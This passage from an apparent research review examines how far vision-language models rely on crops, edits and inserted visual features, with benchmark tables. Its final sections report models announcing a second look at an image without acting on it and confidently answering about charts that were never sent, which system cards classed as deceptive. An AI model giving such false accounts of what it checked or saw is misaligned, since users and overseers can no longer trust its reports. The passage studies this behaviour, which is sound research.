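| Doubao-Seed-1.8 | 41.36 | 86.39 | 91.62 | 47.00 | 86.50 | 92.00 |
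| GPT-5.4 | 42.41 | 75.92 | 97.38 | 43.50 | 64.50 | 94.50 |
| GPT-5.2 | 38.74 | 76.44 | 95.81 | 16.00 | 70.00 | 87.50 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 33.51 | 80.63 | 93.72 | 47.50 | 38.50 | 90.50 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.13 | 82.72 | 93.19 | 42.50 | 36.50 | 86.00 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 34.03 | 85.34 | 92.67 | 39.50 | 35.00 | 84.00 |

The models scored 75.92% to 87.43% on V\* with black crops, compared with 91.62% to 97.38% with real ones. *VisualNeedle* concludes that models can largely solve such benchmarks with limited dependence on what the crops show. The level of the black-crop scores supports this conclusion.

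Research on other benchmarks has found similar results when the photograph itself is damaged. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on POPE, which asks whether a named object is in the picture. They blacked out the pixels of objects that were present, and the models still said the object was there in 67% to 94% of cases. The black shape keeps the object's outline, and the surrounding scene gives more clues, so a model can answer correctly without seeing the object clearly.

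But the gaps on V\* are too large to dismiss, averaging 11.8 points and ranging from 5.2 for Doubao-Seed-1.8 to 21.5 for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 got 5 of 191 questions wrong with real crops and 46 with black ones. It lost almost as many points on V\* as on VisualNeedle, where it lost 22.9, and Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking lost more on V\* than on VisualNeedle. The two benchmarks differ more clearly in the share of right answers that the black crops removed, which was at least 22% on V\* and 73% on VisualNeedle for GPT-5.4, and 13% and 79% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

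A model's score with black crops doesn't show by itself whether the model gains a good deal from real crops or nothing. In the audit by Wang and colleagues, DeepEyes scored 82.9% on V\* with black crops, in the middle of the range for these nine models, but only 83.3% with real ones.

Ge, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Does a Zoom Actually Add?*, tested how much an ideal crop can add on V\*. They gave the model the region around the annotated target as a second picture, so that poor search could not affect the result. With the photographs at native resolution, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 79% to 84% without the crop and 11 to 15 points more with it. The average gap of 11.8 points in the black-crop test is about the same size, although the models and set-up differ.

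They then shrank the first picture to about a seventeenth of its pixels and kept the questions the same. Those two models and a third, InternVL3-8B, scored 48% to 59% from the first picture alone, but still scored above 90% with the crop added. The gain from adding a crop rose to more than 30 points because the models did worse without it.

Ge and colleagues also found that most of this gain did not require new detail. Enlarging the pixels that the model had already received in the shrunken picture was enough to fix 69% to 73% of the V\* errors that the ideal crop corrected. Enlarging gives the region more tokens, so the model can read what it had missed. A crop can therefore change an answer without adding any information to the first picture, which matters for any argument that a crop is redundant because it only repeats part of the photograph.

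Dependence on crops therefore varies with the model, the task and the image resolution. Gemini 3.1 Pro got most of its right answers on VisualNeedle through its crops, but its 84% on V\* with black crops might, on its own, have suggested that it made little use of them. Showing that a model can't use crops requires questions it can't answer from the photograph and crops that contain the answer, so a null result on an easy benchmark isn't enough.

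### When the black image itself does harm

On HR-Bench, Qwen3.5-Plus, Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking scored 4.5 to 9 points lower with black crops than with the question alone, even though they also had the full photograph in the black-crop condition. Lost evidence can't explain these three results, so receiving black images, or how the models reacted to them, must have interfered with their answers.

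Scores in *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) allow a rough estimate of the damage for one of them. Without tools, the 235B Thinking model scored 84.3% on the 4K version of HR-Bench and 76.6% on the 8K version. In the *VisualNeedle* experiments, the same model scored 84.0% with real crops and 35.0% with black ones. The real crops appear to have added about seven points at most, while the black ones lowered the score by more than 40. The 49-point gap between real and black crops therefore greatly overstates the value of the evidence.

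On V\*, by contrast, the model's reported score without tools is 85.9%, practically the same as its 85.3% with black crops. The black crops seem to have done no harm, so the 7.3-point gap is a reasonable estimate of what the real crops contributed. The two sources used different prompts and software, so neither estimate is exact.

The score on HR-Bench may have collapsed because some runs ended without an answer. If the model was still right 76.6% of the time when it answered, leaving just over half of the questions unanswered would lower its score to 35%. The model might also have treated the black image as evidence, for instance by concluding that the object was absent. *VisualNeedle* reports neither the number of unanswered runs nor the models' replies for this condition, so the cause is unknown.

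The way an image is degraded can affect whether a model commits to an answer. Lan and colleagues gave their models an explicit "unknown" option. Qwen3-VL-32B chose it 5% of the time when three quarters of the photograph was blacked out, and 81% of the time when the photograph had heavy noise. Gemma-3-12B behaved similarly, while most of the other models hardly ever chose it. The study altered the input photographs, not crops, but it shows that blacking out an image and adding noise are not interchangeable ways of removing evidence.

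### Why smaller models lost more to random crops

The losses on V\* with black crops were much smaller than those Wang and colleagues found with random crops. With random crops, neither Qwen3-VL-8B nor the 4B version reached 50% in three runs each, whereas none of the nine large models fell below 75% with black crops. There are several possible explanations for this difference, but no experiment has yet isolated any of them.

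One difference is the image substituted for the crop. A model may make fewer new attempts after a visibly blank crop than after a plausible wrong one, and in the tests by Wang and colleagues, both small Qwen3-VL models scored much better with black images than with random crops. But Mini-o3 did worse, scoring 13.6% with black images and 23.6% with random crops. On VisualNeedle, random crops that avoided the target hurt GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro no more than black ones did. The choice of substitute evidently affects the small Qwen3-VL models, but it can't explain the whole difference, since even with black images they scored over 20 points below the 235B version.

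The call limit may explain more. Wang and colleagues allowed 12 calls and *VisualNeedle* allowed 100, so a model that makes 15 calls before answering would fail under the first limit but could still answer under the second. The 8B model's large recovery when told to answer at the limit is consistent with this. But a higher limit would not help a model that never stops making calls, and it did not prevent the collapse of three models on HR-Bench.

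The prompts also differ. Wang and colleagues used each model's official tool prompt. The *VisualNeedle* prompt tells the model to avoid redundant crops, and the tool requires a reason for each request that explains how the request differs from earlier ones. Both might discourage loops. But the same prompt also tells the model not to guess when it could inspect a region more closely, which might encourage them.

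Finally, the models differ in size and training. The 235B model is a "Thinking" version, trained to reason at length before answering, while the 4B and 8B models are "Instruct" versions. A larger model may be better at recognising that the tool is broken and returning to the photograph. It may also have cropped less often on V\*, so that the black images affected fewer answers. An experiment could separate most of these explanations by running the small and large Qwen3-VL models with the same prompt, both kinds of substitute and both call limits, and counting the unanswered runs.

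## Corrupting drawn, annotated and inserted images

A crop can show the wrong place, but all its content comes from the photograph. Some models also request lines, highlights or labels while they reason, and others generate new pictures or internal states that stand in for pictures. These can be false in ways that a crop can't. For example, a highlight may land on the wrong object, or a drawing of a rotated shape may show it the wrong way up. They can also supply something the photograph doesn't contain. Relying on them can therefore help a model more than relying on crops, but it can also do more harm.

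### Planned, executed and falsified edits

*See2Think* (Yan, Yan et al., 2026) tested GPT-5.5, o3, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3-VL-32B on 1,200 problems. Six hundred involve structured pictures such as geometry diagrams, puzzles and circuits. Another 200 show computer-generated 3D scenes and ask about the objects' attributes, positions or number. The remaining 400 concern robots, everyday situations and physical events.

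The researchers removed problems that could be solved from a good description of the picture. One model described each picture in detail, and another tried to answer from the description alone. The researchers dropped any problem that the second model solved in at least three of five attempts. The remaining problems call for the picture, but a model may still be able to solve them directly from the original, without an edited version.

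Each model worked under four conditions.

- With text reasoning, it reasoned in words about the original picture.
- With planned edits, it could request a highlight, line, label or crop, but received nothing back.
- With executed edits, a separate image editor carried out each request and returned the result.
- With falsified edits, the editor instead changed something that mattered to the problem and kept the picture natural-looking. The model got no warning.

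The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first for all 1,200 problems and then for the 3D scenes.

| Model | All, text | All, planned | All, executed | All, falsified | 3D, text | 3D, planned | 3D, executed | 3D, falsified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2 | 48.0 | 44.6 | 42.3 | 52.5 | 57.0 | 52.5 | 47.5 |
| o3 | 43.5 | 40.8 | 43.8 | 39.3 | 63.5 | 64.0 | 67.5 | 48.0 |
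| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0 | 58.2 | 56.2 | 53.9 | 77.5 | 80.5 | 77.5 | 64.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7 | 37.2 | 35.7 | 34.8 | 60.0 | 58.0 | 57.0 | 40.0 |

Only o3 did best with executed edits, and it got three more problems right than with text reasoning. GPT-5.5 got 67 fewer right with executed edits than with text reasoning. Geometry and spatial puzzles, two of the twelve categories, account for 63 of those, with accuracy falling from 81% to 46% on geometry and from 69% to 41% on spatial puzzles. The returned pictures can't explain the whole decline, because accuracy on geometry had already fallen to 60% when GPT-5.5 only planned its edits. GPT-5.5 was prompted to give one step at a time when planning edits but a complete solution when reasoning in text, and that difference alone may have lowered its accuracy. On geometry, GPT-5.5 did better with falsified edits (55%) than with executed ones.

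The executed and falsified conditions use the same prompt, so the comparison between them is cleaner. Averaged over the four models, falsification lowered scores by 13.6 points on 3D scenes, 0.1 on structured pictures and 0.4 on the remaining problems. The 3D scenes make up a sixth of the benchmark but account for about nine tenths of the loss. On these scenes, o3 lost a net 39 of 200 problems, while GPT-5.5 lost only ten. In one of the problems o3 lost, false markers led it to count five objects instead of two.

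### Why correct edits may not help when false ones do harm

In 3D scenes, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 58% with planned edits, 57% with executed edits and 40% with falsified ones. The first two scores suggest that the edits had no utility, and the last two show that the model depended on them. These findings are compatible because a model that can answer directly from the original image doesn't need a correct edit, but a false one can still mislead it. Suppose a model has to count the red cars in a scene, and all three are visible in the original picture. An edit that correctly outlines them leaves the answer at three, but one that paints a fourth car red may change it to four if the model relies on the edit over the original.

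Deletion tests can't detect this kind of dependence, because they show whether a model needs its intermediate images but not whether a false one would change its answer. The near-zero losses after deletion in DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner and Thyme don't rule out that a doctored crop would change those models' answers, so an image tool that adds nothing to accuracy may still introduce errors.

The executed edits were also often wrong, a second reason they might not help. Yan and colleagues had GPT-5.4 pick the most important edit in each trace and score it 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of three criteria: whether the request aimed at relevant evidence, whether the returned picture carried out the request, and whether the later reasoning used what the picture showed.

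| Model | Choosing the edit | Executing it | Using it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.985 | 0.616 | 0.772 |
| o3 | 0.978 | 0.614 | 0.830 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.976 | 0.630 | 0.694 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.958 | 0.594 | 0.871 |

The judge gave full marks for execution to only 29% of the 4,800 edits, half marks to 65% and no marks to 6%. The high scores for choosing are not comparable with the relevance rates for crops, because the scores measure the quality of the request, not of the returned image. A request to highlight the right car can score 1 even if the highlight lands on a different car.

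Poor execution caused some of the harm. In the 3D scenes where the editor failed completely, models scored 9.3 points lower than they had with planned edits. But even faithful edits gave no net benefit on these problems. Among the 1,375 edits with full marks, carrying out the plan corrected 121 wrong answers and made 121 right answers wrong.

Extra pictures may offset some of their own benefit simply by being present. In *Distilling Visual Reasoning into Text Space*, pictures placed between reasoning steps made the text that followed harder for a model to predict, and the effect grew in later steps. Irrelevant visual content, such as a plain grey background, made the problem worse.

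Qwen3-VL-32B had the highest score for using its edits but the lowest accuracy, so a model can use a picture and still reach the wrong answer. In 3D scenes, though, falsifying the pictures did more harm, on average, when the model appeared to rely on them. Accuracy fell by 3.5 points where the judge had scored use at 0, by 10.3 points where the score was 0.5, and by 15.5 points where it was 1. The relation was weak or irregular on the other two groups of problems.

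Two people reviewed the judge's scores on 240 traces. They accepted 75% of the scores for choosing, 70% for executing and 80% for using as fully reasonable, and at least 93% of each as partly reasonable or better. They differed considerably on execution, where one fully accepted 84% of the scores and the other 57%. They could also see the judge's scores, which makes agreement more likely than if they had scored the traces blind. The figure of about 0.6 for execution is therefore rough, but the gap between choosing and executing is large enough that a fair amount of error would not close it.

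### How many answers did the false edits change?

Yan and colleagues report that falsified edits changed the meaning of the answer on 32.7% of problems for Gemini 3.5 Flash, 50.6% for o3, 52.0% for GPT-5.5 and 54.2% for Qwen3-VL-32B. For GPT-5.5, 624 answers changed but the net loss was only 28 correct answers, so these high rates may not mean equally high dependence on the edits. The rates include changes from one wrong answer to another, and most of the problems have free-form answers, which leave plenty of room for such changes.

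The paper does not measure how often answers change on a rerun with the edits executed both times, and it doesn't give the sampling temperature, so the share of the 624 that would have changed anyway is unknown. The editor would also generate new images on a rerun, adding another source of variation.

The background rate of answer changes seems high. Correctness changed on about 20% of problems between planned and executed edits, neither of which was deliberately falsified, so the answers must have changed at least that often. The prompts differed, so this isn't a true rerun either. In *Mental Imagery That Matters*, Luo, Dugad and colleagues (2026) corrupted a model's internal visual states, and 15% to 17% of its final answers changed even though its accuracy did not fall.

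Setting the temperature to 0 is meant to remove randomness, but it would not necessarily solve the problem, because a model can still produce different outputs from the same input. In *VBVR-Pro*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had six vision-language models score the same videos twice at that setting, and between 55% and 93% of the scores changed. The changes were at most 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a fine-grained score changes more easily than an answer, so these percentages can't be used to estimate how often answers would change.

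The drop in accuracy is the evidence that answers about 3D scenes depend on the edits. o3 solved a net 39 fewer problems out of 200, which random variation would not explain. The range of 33% to 54% does not measure the share of answers that depend on the edits.

The accuracy losses may understate the harm from falsified edits, because those edits often failed too. In a manual check of 120 of them, 57% failed none of the five criteria, which included changing relevant content in a wrong direction and looking plausible. Accuracy fell by 8.8 points on those 68 problems. Including edits that failed one criterion raised the number of problems to 94 and reduced the loss to 3.2 points. The better falsifications did more harm, but the two losses amount to only six and three problems, so they are weak evidence of the effect's size.

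### Inserted features that decide the answer

Dependence is much stronger in the model from *Visual Scaffolding* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a version of Qwen3-VL-4B-Thinking extended to bring parts of the picture into its chain of thought without cropping.

1. The encoder processes the picture once as usual and once at double size. The second pass gives a finer grid of features, each a list of numbers describing a small patch.
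2. While reasoning, the model writes a special token that requests visual evidence.
3. A small added network compares the current state of the reasoning with every patch in the grid and selects the patches that match.
4. The system inserts the features of those patches into the chain of thought, where all later steps can use them, and the model goes on writing.

A reader can see which patches the model selected but can't view the inserted features as a picture.

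Both tasks use computer-generated images. In the first, the model counts objects of a given kind, size or tilt in cluttered images of up to 179 objects. In the second, it follows three to seven curves through their crossings and reports which endpoints are connected. The model scored 66.4% on counting and 72.5% on following curves, compared with 22.1% and 68.9% for GPT-5.5. DeepEyes, Pixel Reasoner, Thyme and Mini-o3 all scored below 4% on both tasks.

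To test dependence, Shao, Zhang and colleagues replaced every inserted feature with one from elsewhere in the same image. They kept the original image, the model and the number and position of the inserted features unchanged. With the replacements, the model got only 2.38% of the counting problems right instead of 55.48%, and 2.78% of the path problems instead of 59.44%. (These runs allowed up to 32 features per request. The higher scores above come from a limit of eight, so more visual evidence made this model worse.)

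Loops of repeated requests, which ruined Mini-o3's runs with random crops, don't seem to explain the collapse. Replacing only half of the features lowered the score on paths by 50 points, but the replies stayed about as long as before and the share of invalid answers rose by only one point. Ordinary variation doesn't explain the collapse either, because the model always chose its most probable next token, and replaying unaltered traces produced exactly the same output. The experiment with falsified edits lacks this replay control.

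Replacing just one block of features about halfway through the reasoning lowered accuracy by 41.7 points in a sample of 96 path images and by 22.6 points on 84 counting images. Replacing half of that block lowered accuracy by 7.3 points on the path images and did not lower it on the counting images.

The researchers then tested whether the altered features act only through the words the model writes after them. They changed one block, forced the model to write the same words as before up to its next request, and checked which patches it selected. The selection changed in 71 of the 96 path images and 55 of the 84 counting images. The average overlap between the old and new selections was only 0.36 for path images and 0.45 for counting images, on the same scale as intersection over union. Part of this effect is built in, because the selecting network takes recently inserted features as input.

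With free continuation, the model wrote exactly the same words after the altered block as after the original in 33 of the 96 path images, but then selected different patches. In 13 of these, the answer changed from right to wrong. Someone reading only the text would have seen no sign of the change at the point where the reasoning went wrong.

### Generated pictures and predicted states

Xu and colleagues built 300 kinds of visual puzzle, including mazes, rotations and Sudoku, in which the answer is itself a picture that rule-based programs score from 0 to 1. They trained a model that alternates between text and generated pictures, and it scored 0.638. Removing each intermediate picture before the next step lowered the score to 0.099, and covering it with strong noise lowered the score to 0.190. Removing the intermediate text lowered the score only to 0.533, and contradicting it, such as by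 changing "left" to "right", lowered the score to 0.530. Liu and colleagues found the opposite pattern in DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner, where corrupted text did far more damage than corrupted crops.

Zha, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a branch to Qwen2.5-VL-7B that predicts, as visual tokens, how a Tetris-like shape will look after a rotation. The extended model, WM-VLM, then uses these tokens to choose among four options. It scored 87.5% on flat shapes and 91.0% on 3D shapes of kinds it had seen in training. With the predicted tokens set to zero, it scored 14.0% and 15.5%, and with random tokens, 23.5% and 23.3%. Guessing would give 25%. Shuffling the tokens lowered the scores by only six and ten points, which Zha and colleagues attribute to each token already carrying information about its position.

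A visual state can affect the answer without being an accurate picture. On 3D shapes new to WM-VLM, the predicted state was closer to its own correct state than to the correct states for other questions only 13.4% of the time, although some of these states may have looked alike. The model still answered 71.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 14.4% when the tokens were set to zero.

All these drops are larger than the benefit of the visual states. The table lists them alongside the scores of closely related models that learned the same tasks without visual states or, in the last row, with one picture instead of several. Scores are out of 100.

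| Task | With its visual states | With them removed or corrupted | Related model trained without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting (Shao, Zhang and colleagues) | 55.5 | 2.4 | 7.4 |
| Paths (Shao, Zhang and colleagues) | 59.4 | 2.8 | 53.1 |
| Flat rotation (Zha and colleagues) | 87.5 | 14.0 to 23.5 | 48.3 |
| 3D rotation (Zha and colleagues) | 91.0 | 15.5 to 23.3 | 71.8 |
| Puzzles (Xu and colleagues) | 63.8 | 9.9 to 19.0 | 52.7 |

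On counting, the two measures nearly agree, and the inserted features seem to supply information the model needs. On paths, the features add about six points at this limit (19 at the limit of eight), but corrupting them lowers the score by 57. A model that always received good visual states in training has not learned to work without them, while the related model had to. The last column comes from separately trained models, so the comparison is not exact, but utility and dependence differ here, as they did with the falsified edits.

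### What the strongly dependent models have in common

In all these tasks, the model needs information that is hard to get from the original image or to put into words. The image doesn't contain the rotated shape, and although it does contain the curves, a description such as "the line that bends left after the second crossing" soon becomes useless when six similar lines cross. *VisualNeedle* similarly made crops necessary by asking about details too small to read in the full photograph. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) found that models often bypass their internal visual states, and recommends training on rotation, folding and similar tasks, where those states add something that isn't already visible. Zha and colleagues used its method to construct such tasks.

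Models differ in how easily they can recover the information without the pictures, so a small model may depend heavily on them in a task where a larger model doesn't depend on them at all. Qwen3.8-27B, reasoning at length in text, turned the shapes into coordinates and rotated those, which solved 93.5% of the flat rotation problems without any intermediate picture. Supplying the correct intermediate pictures lowered its score to 87.5%. On 3D shapes, however, it scored 39.8% unaided and 88.8% with the correct pictures.

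Even a suitable task doesn't guarantee that a model will use the pictures it generates. Zha and colleagues also trained a version of WM-VLM that produces actual pixels. It scored 47.3% on the flat shapes, and 49.3% when they replaced its pictures with plain white ones. This version evidently didn't use its pictures, although the main version relied on its predicted states for the same problems.

The second common factor is that the models were trained to use their visual states. Shao, Zhang and colleagues marked the correct patches in 72,000 training examples and inserted those patches' features, so the model learned to continue from the right evidence. WM-VLM learned first to predict the rotated shape and then to reason from its own predictions. Training both skills at once from scratch left accuracy near chance.

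Luo and colleagues explain why ordinary training can leave visual states unused. They examined four models that produce visual states between stretches of text. Removing, swapping or shuffling the states had little effect on the probability of the model's own answer, and in most cases doing the same to the text had a larger effect. *Beyond Visual Memory* (2026) reports similar insensitivity in another model. It attributes most of the benefit to the markers around the states and how they redirect the model's attention.

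The usual training for such models first makes the states resemble a helpful picture and then scores only the text. A model that ignores its states can do equally well on both if it can produce the right text some other way. Luo and colleagues therefore added a penalty for predicting the same words with and without the visual states, and combined it with training from a copy of the model that has access to the correct answer. When they corrupted the retrained model's states and let it continue freely, 29% to 37% of its answers changed, compared with 15% to 17% before retraining. The corruption now lowered accuracy by up to nine points.

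This is good evidence that training can make a model depend on its visual states, but the penalty encourages the model to react to them whether or not it reacts sensibly. Average accuracy on nine benchmarks rose by 2.7 points over the earlier stage of training. Rewarding relevant crops is another way to try to prevent idle cropping.

A special penalty isn't always necessary, though. The second stage of WM-VLM's training also scored only the text, yet the model still came to depend on its predicted states. This is probably because text alone worked poorly, as the text-only version of the model got fewer than half of the flat rotations right. The states also had to be accurate enough to help. When the first stage of training was short, WM-VLM did no better than the text-only model, and its accuracy jumped only after longer training had made the predicted states more accurate.

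## False reports of looking and of what was seen

A model can depend on its images and still describe them falsely, so changing its crops and checking whether its answer changes reveals little about whether its reports are accurate. Checking their accuracy requires comparing what the model wrote with what it did and what the images showed. Researchers have documented models that write that they are looking again but correct nothing, describe images they were not given, and misdescribe crops they requested.

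The same false sentence can have different causes. Suppose a model writes that the letters in a crop are gold when they are black. If it misread the colour, the error is misperception. If it wrote a likely colour without any visual evidence, the error is invention. If it identified the letters as black in its private reasoning but wrote gold in its reply anyway, that is deception. Comparing the sentence with the crop shows that the report is false, but not which of these happened.

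### Announcing a second look

Models often interrupt their reasoning with a remark such as "Wait, let me check the figure again". *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models actually check the figure after such a remark. Its test, VisualSwap, involves no crops or tool calls, so the remark is the only visible sign of a second look.

1. The model receives picture A and a question, and reasons its way to an answer.
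2. The researchers add a sentence to the end of that reasoning, in the model's own voice, announcing another look at the figure.
3. They replace picture A with picture B, which looks much the same but has a different correct answer.
4. The model continues writing, and they score its final answer against picture B.

In one pair, a marked angle is 60° in picture A and 50° in picture B, and the question asks for another angle that depends on it. A model that rechecks the figure should find 50° and correct its calculation. In the failure that Shi and colleagues show, the model writes that it is rechecking the figure but keeps using 60° and gives the old answer.

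The test set has 800 such pairs, 200 from each of four benchmarks of mathematics, charts and specialist knowledge. Picture B comes from the benchmark, and annotators made picture A from it with an image-editing model, changing only details that affect the answer. The table gives average accuracy, in percent, on an ordinary run and after the swap. Each row compares the Instruct and Thinking versions of a model.

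| Model | Instruct, ordinary → swapped | Drop | Thinking, ordinary → swapped | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 69.1 → 46.6 | 22.5 | 76.0 → 36.6 | 39.4 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 79.6 → 61.8 | 17.9 | 84.9 → 36.6 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 70.5 → 49.6 | 20.9 | 81.1 → 26.6 | 54.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 81.1 → 61.3 | 19.9 | 88.8 → 34.1 | 54.6 |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL | 63.3 → 29.0 | 34.3 | 79.9 → 19.6 | 60.3 |
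| Kimi-VL | 48.4 → 21.4 | 27.0 | 69.8 → 27.4 | 42.4 |

The paper's tables are inconsistent about which picture the ordinary scores refer to. This matters little, because each model's scores on the two pictures differed by at most 6.3 points when it saw them separately. The models can therefore solve both versions, and the drop comes from seeing the old reasoning.

Shi and colleagues say that thinking models are nearly three times as vulnerable as Instruct models. That holds for the three larger Qwen3-VL pairs, in which the thinking model's drop is about 2.7 times the Instruct model's. The ratio is 1.6 to 1.8 for the other pairs in the table, and only 1.1 and 1.5 for two thinking models built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, compared with that model. Shi and colleagues also conclude that larger models often fare worse. But the 8B, 32B and 235B Qwen3-VL thinking models all ended between 34% and 37%, so scale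 evidently neither helped them nor did much harm. The 235B model's drop is bigger because it started higher.

Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking did worse after the swap when more of the old reasoning was kept. It averaged 67.5% when the researchers kept only the first quarter, 40.8% with three quarters, and 34.1% with all of it. The main test keeps the complete reasoning, which normally includes a stated answer, so the model has to overturn a finished solution.

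The added sentence may be artificial, so Shi and colleagues also swapped the picture at points where the models had announced a check in their own words. The thinking models did this unprompted, and the Instruct models did it after instructions to reflect. Accuracy was about the same for the two thinking models they tried and 8 to 12 points lower for the two Instruct models. Ten other wordings of the announcement gave similar results to the original.

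### When the user asks for the check

The result changed when the request to re-examine the image came from the user. Shi and colleagues ended the model's first reply and made the request in a new turn, with the old reasoning and picture B still in the context.

| Model | Ordinary run | Model announces a check | User asks for a check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 69.1 | 46.6 | 58.2 |
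| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 76.0 | 36.6 | 67.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Instruct | 81.1 | 61.3 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking | 88.8 | 34.1 | 85.4 |

The largest thinking model recovered almost completely, so neither the length of its context nor the difficulty of picture B can explain its earlier failure. Gemini 3 Flash also did well when the user asked, scoring 86.1% compared with 88.5% on an ordinary run. The researchers couldn't run the main test on it because outsiders can't insert text into the middle of a closed model's reply.

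They then tested which part of the user's request mattered. An empty user turn, containing only the turn markers, changed accuracy by less than four points. A strange warning in the model's own reply, with a mention of an image mismatch and an instruction to inspect again, raised Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking's accuracy to 47.8%. This was still far below the 85.4% it reached when the user asked it to look again. Both the new turn and the request seem to be needed. A plausible reason is that models learn in training to treat a user's request to look again as a sign that something is wrong, while their own "let me check" usually comes before a confirmation.

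### Whether a missed swap means the model did not look

The researchers restart the computation with picture B in place of picture A, so the model processes the whole context afresh and has no opportunity to see the picture change. The context contains one picture and a piece of the model's own reasoning that doesn't fit it. VisualSwap therefore tests whether a model corrects its earlier text when the text contradicts the picture.

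A model could fail this test because it didn't look at the picture, or because it looked but trusted its earlier text. Trusting the text would make some sense, since these models usually get the question right the first time and their earlier reasoning is normally good evidence about the picture. Five volunteers each compared 50 pairs of pictures and found every difference, but they had been told to look for one. Their perfect score shows that the changes are visible, but not how often a person who had just solved the problem would notice them.

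Shi and colleagues use attention to argue that the models barely look. Attention is the set of weights that determine how much each earlier token contributes to the one being written. For each new token t, they add up the weights A on all image tokens v, then average over the H attention heads in a layer:

S(t) = (1/H) Σₕ Σᵥ Aₕ(t, v).

The table gives this score for the 100 tokens before and after each kind of request, averaged over 100 sampled cases, in one layer of each model.

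| Model | Model announces a check, before → after | User asks, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, layer 21 | 2.54 → 4.98 | 1.80 → 6.49 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, layer 55 | 1.35 → 2.41 | 0.65 → 2.85 |

Attention to the picture nearly doubled in these two layers after a self-announced check, though Shi and colleagues call the shift negligible. The rise after a user's request was about twice as large, partly because attention started from a lower level. The level reached after a request was only 18% higher in the 235B model and 30% higher in the 8B model than after a self-announced check. These numbers fit a model that looks a little less carefully during its self-announced checks much better than one that doesn't look at all.

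A more direct experiment supports part of their explanation. They doubled the attention weights on image tokens while the model wrote its check, and accuracy rose from 36.6% to 54.8% for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and from 46.6% to 54.5% for the Instruct version. More attention to the image therefore helps, but the thinking model recovered less than half of the accuracy it had lost. Something else must account for the rest, presumably the influence of the model's own earlier text.

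The strongest evidence that models announce a look at the picture without taking one comes from a control with unrelated pictures, where the mismatch between picture and reasoning should be obvious. A judge model counted how often the model explicitly noticed the mismatch and either refused to answer or changed its answer. Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking did so in 35.6% of cases after announcing a check itself, and in 98.3% when the user asked for one. The Instruct versions did so in about 70% of cases without a request from the user. These results don't prove that no visual processing took place, since a model might register the mismatch and not mention it. They do show that an announced check often didn't lead the model to report the mismatch and act on it.

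Some runs did catch the error. After the swap, the 235B thinking model gave the correct new answer on 228 of the 675 questions it had solved on the first picture. In one printed success, picture A shows a parabola and picture B shows a V-shaped graph. The model reports the V shape, states that it had misidentified the function, and solves the problem again. Its statement is false because it had read picture A correctly, but a mistake was the sensible explanation given the evidence available to it.

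If a model writes that it is looking at the picture again, that is weak evidence that it checked its answer against the picture and the answer held up. The description that follows is easier to judge. If the model writes that an angle is 60° when the picture shows 50°, the description is wrong regardless of how much attention the model gave the picture.

### Answers about pictures that nobody sent

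Removing the picture makes it easier to tell when a model is inventing what it saw, since it has nothing to misread. OpenAI ran such a test for its 2025 GPT-5 system card by deleting all the charts from CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts. A good response would point out that the chart is missing.

The card classifies 87% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 9% for GPT-5's thinking version. OpenAI's launch announcement gives o3's figure as 86.7% and describes the responses as confident answers about images that weren't there. The percentage measures how often o3 answered, not how often it was right.

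The 9% figure did not hold in OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which separates prompts with a strict output format, such as a request for only an integer, from more lenient ones. The table also includes a related test in which the model must browse the web but every call to the browsing tool fails. All figures are percentages, and the GPT-5 models are the thinking versions.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
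|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing chart, first version of the test | 87 | 9 | – | – |
| Missing chart, strict output format | – | – | 34.3 | 88.8 |
| Missing chart, lenient output format | – | – | 34.1 | 54.0 |
| Browsing tool that only returns errors | 61 | 11 | 9.4 | 9.1 |

OpenAI attributes GPT-5.2's high rate partly to the strict prompts, which put following the instructions in conflict with declining to answer. This is a fair defence of some of the 88.8%, because an answer of just "7" doesn't describe a chart, and the prompt left no room for an explanation. But the strict format can't excuse GPT-5.2's answers to 54% of the lenient prompts, 20 percentage points more than GPT-5.1 answered.

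The difference between 9% and 34% is harder to interpret. The first card gives the share of responses classed as deceptive, while according to the update the test measures whether the model attempts an answer, so the scoring may differ. GPT-5's low score also comes from a test that closely resembles its training, in which OpenAI gave it requests with important content removed, including questions about unavailable images, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do the task.

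Of these results, the browsing ones are the closest to the case of a failing crop tool. They stayed near 10% while the missing-chart rate rose, so a model can report a broken tool fairly reliably and still answer questions about a missing image. All four models are now old. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) gives no missing-chart rate in its baseline evaluations and instead reports deceptive behaviour on representative user requests.

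### Mirages

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) studied the same behaviour in models from several companies. It defines a mirage as a case where a model describes a non-existent visual input without expressing uncertainty or acknowledging an assumption. It distinguishes this from ordinary hallucination, where a model adds a false detail to something real, because in a mirage the whole conversation rests on an input that was never provided.

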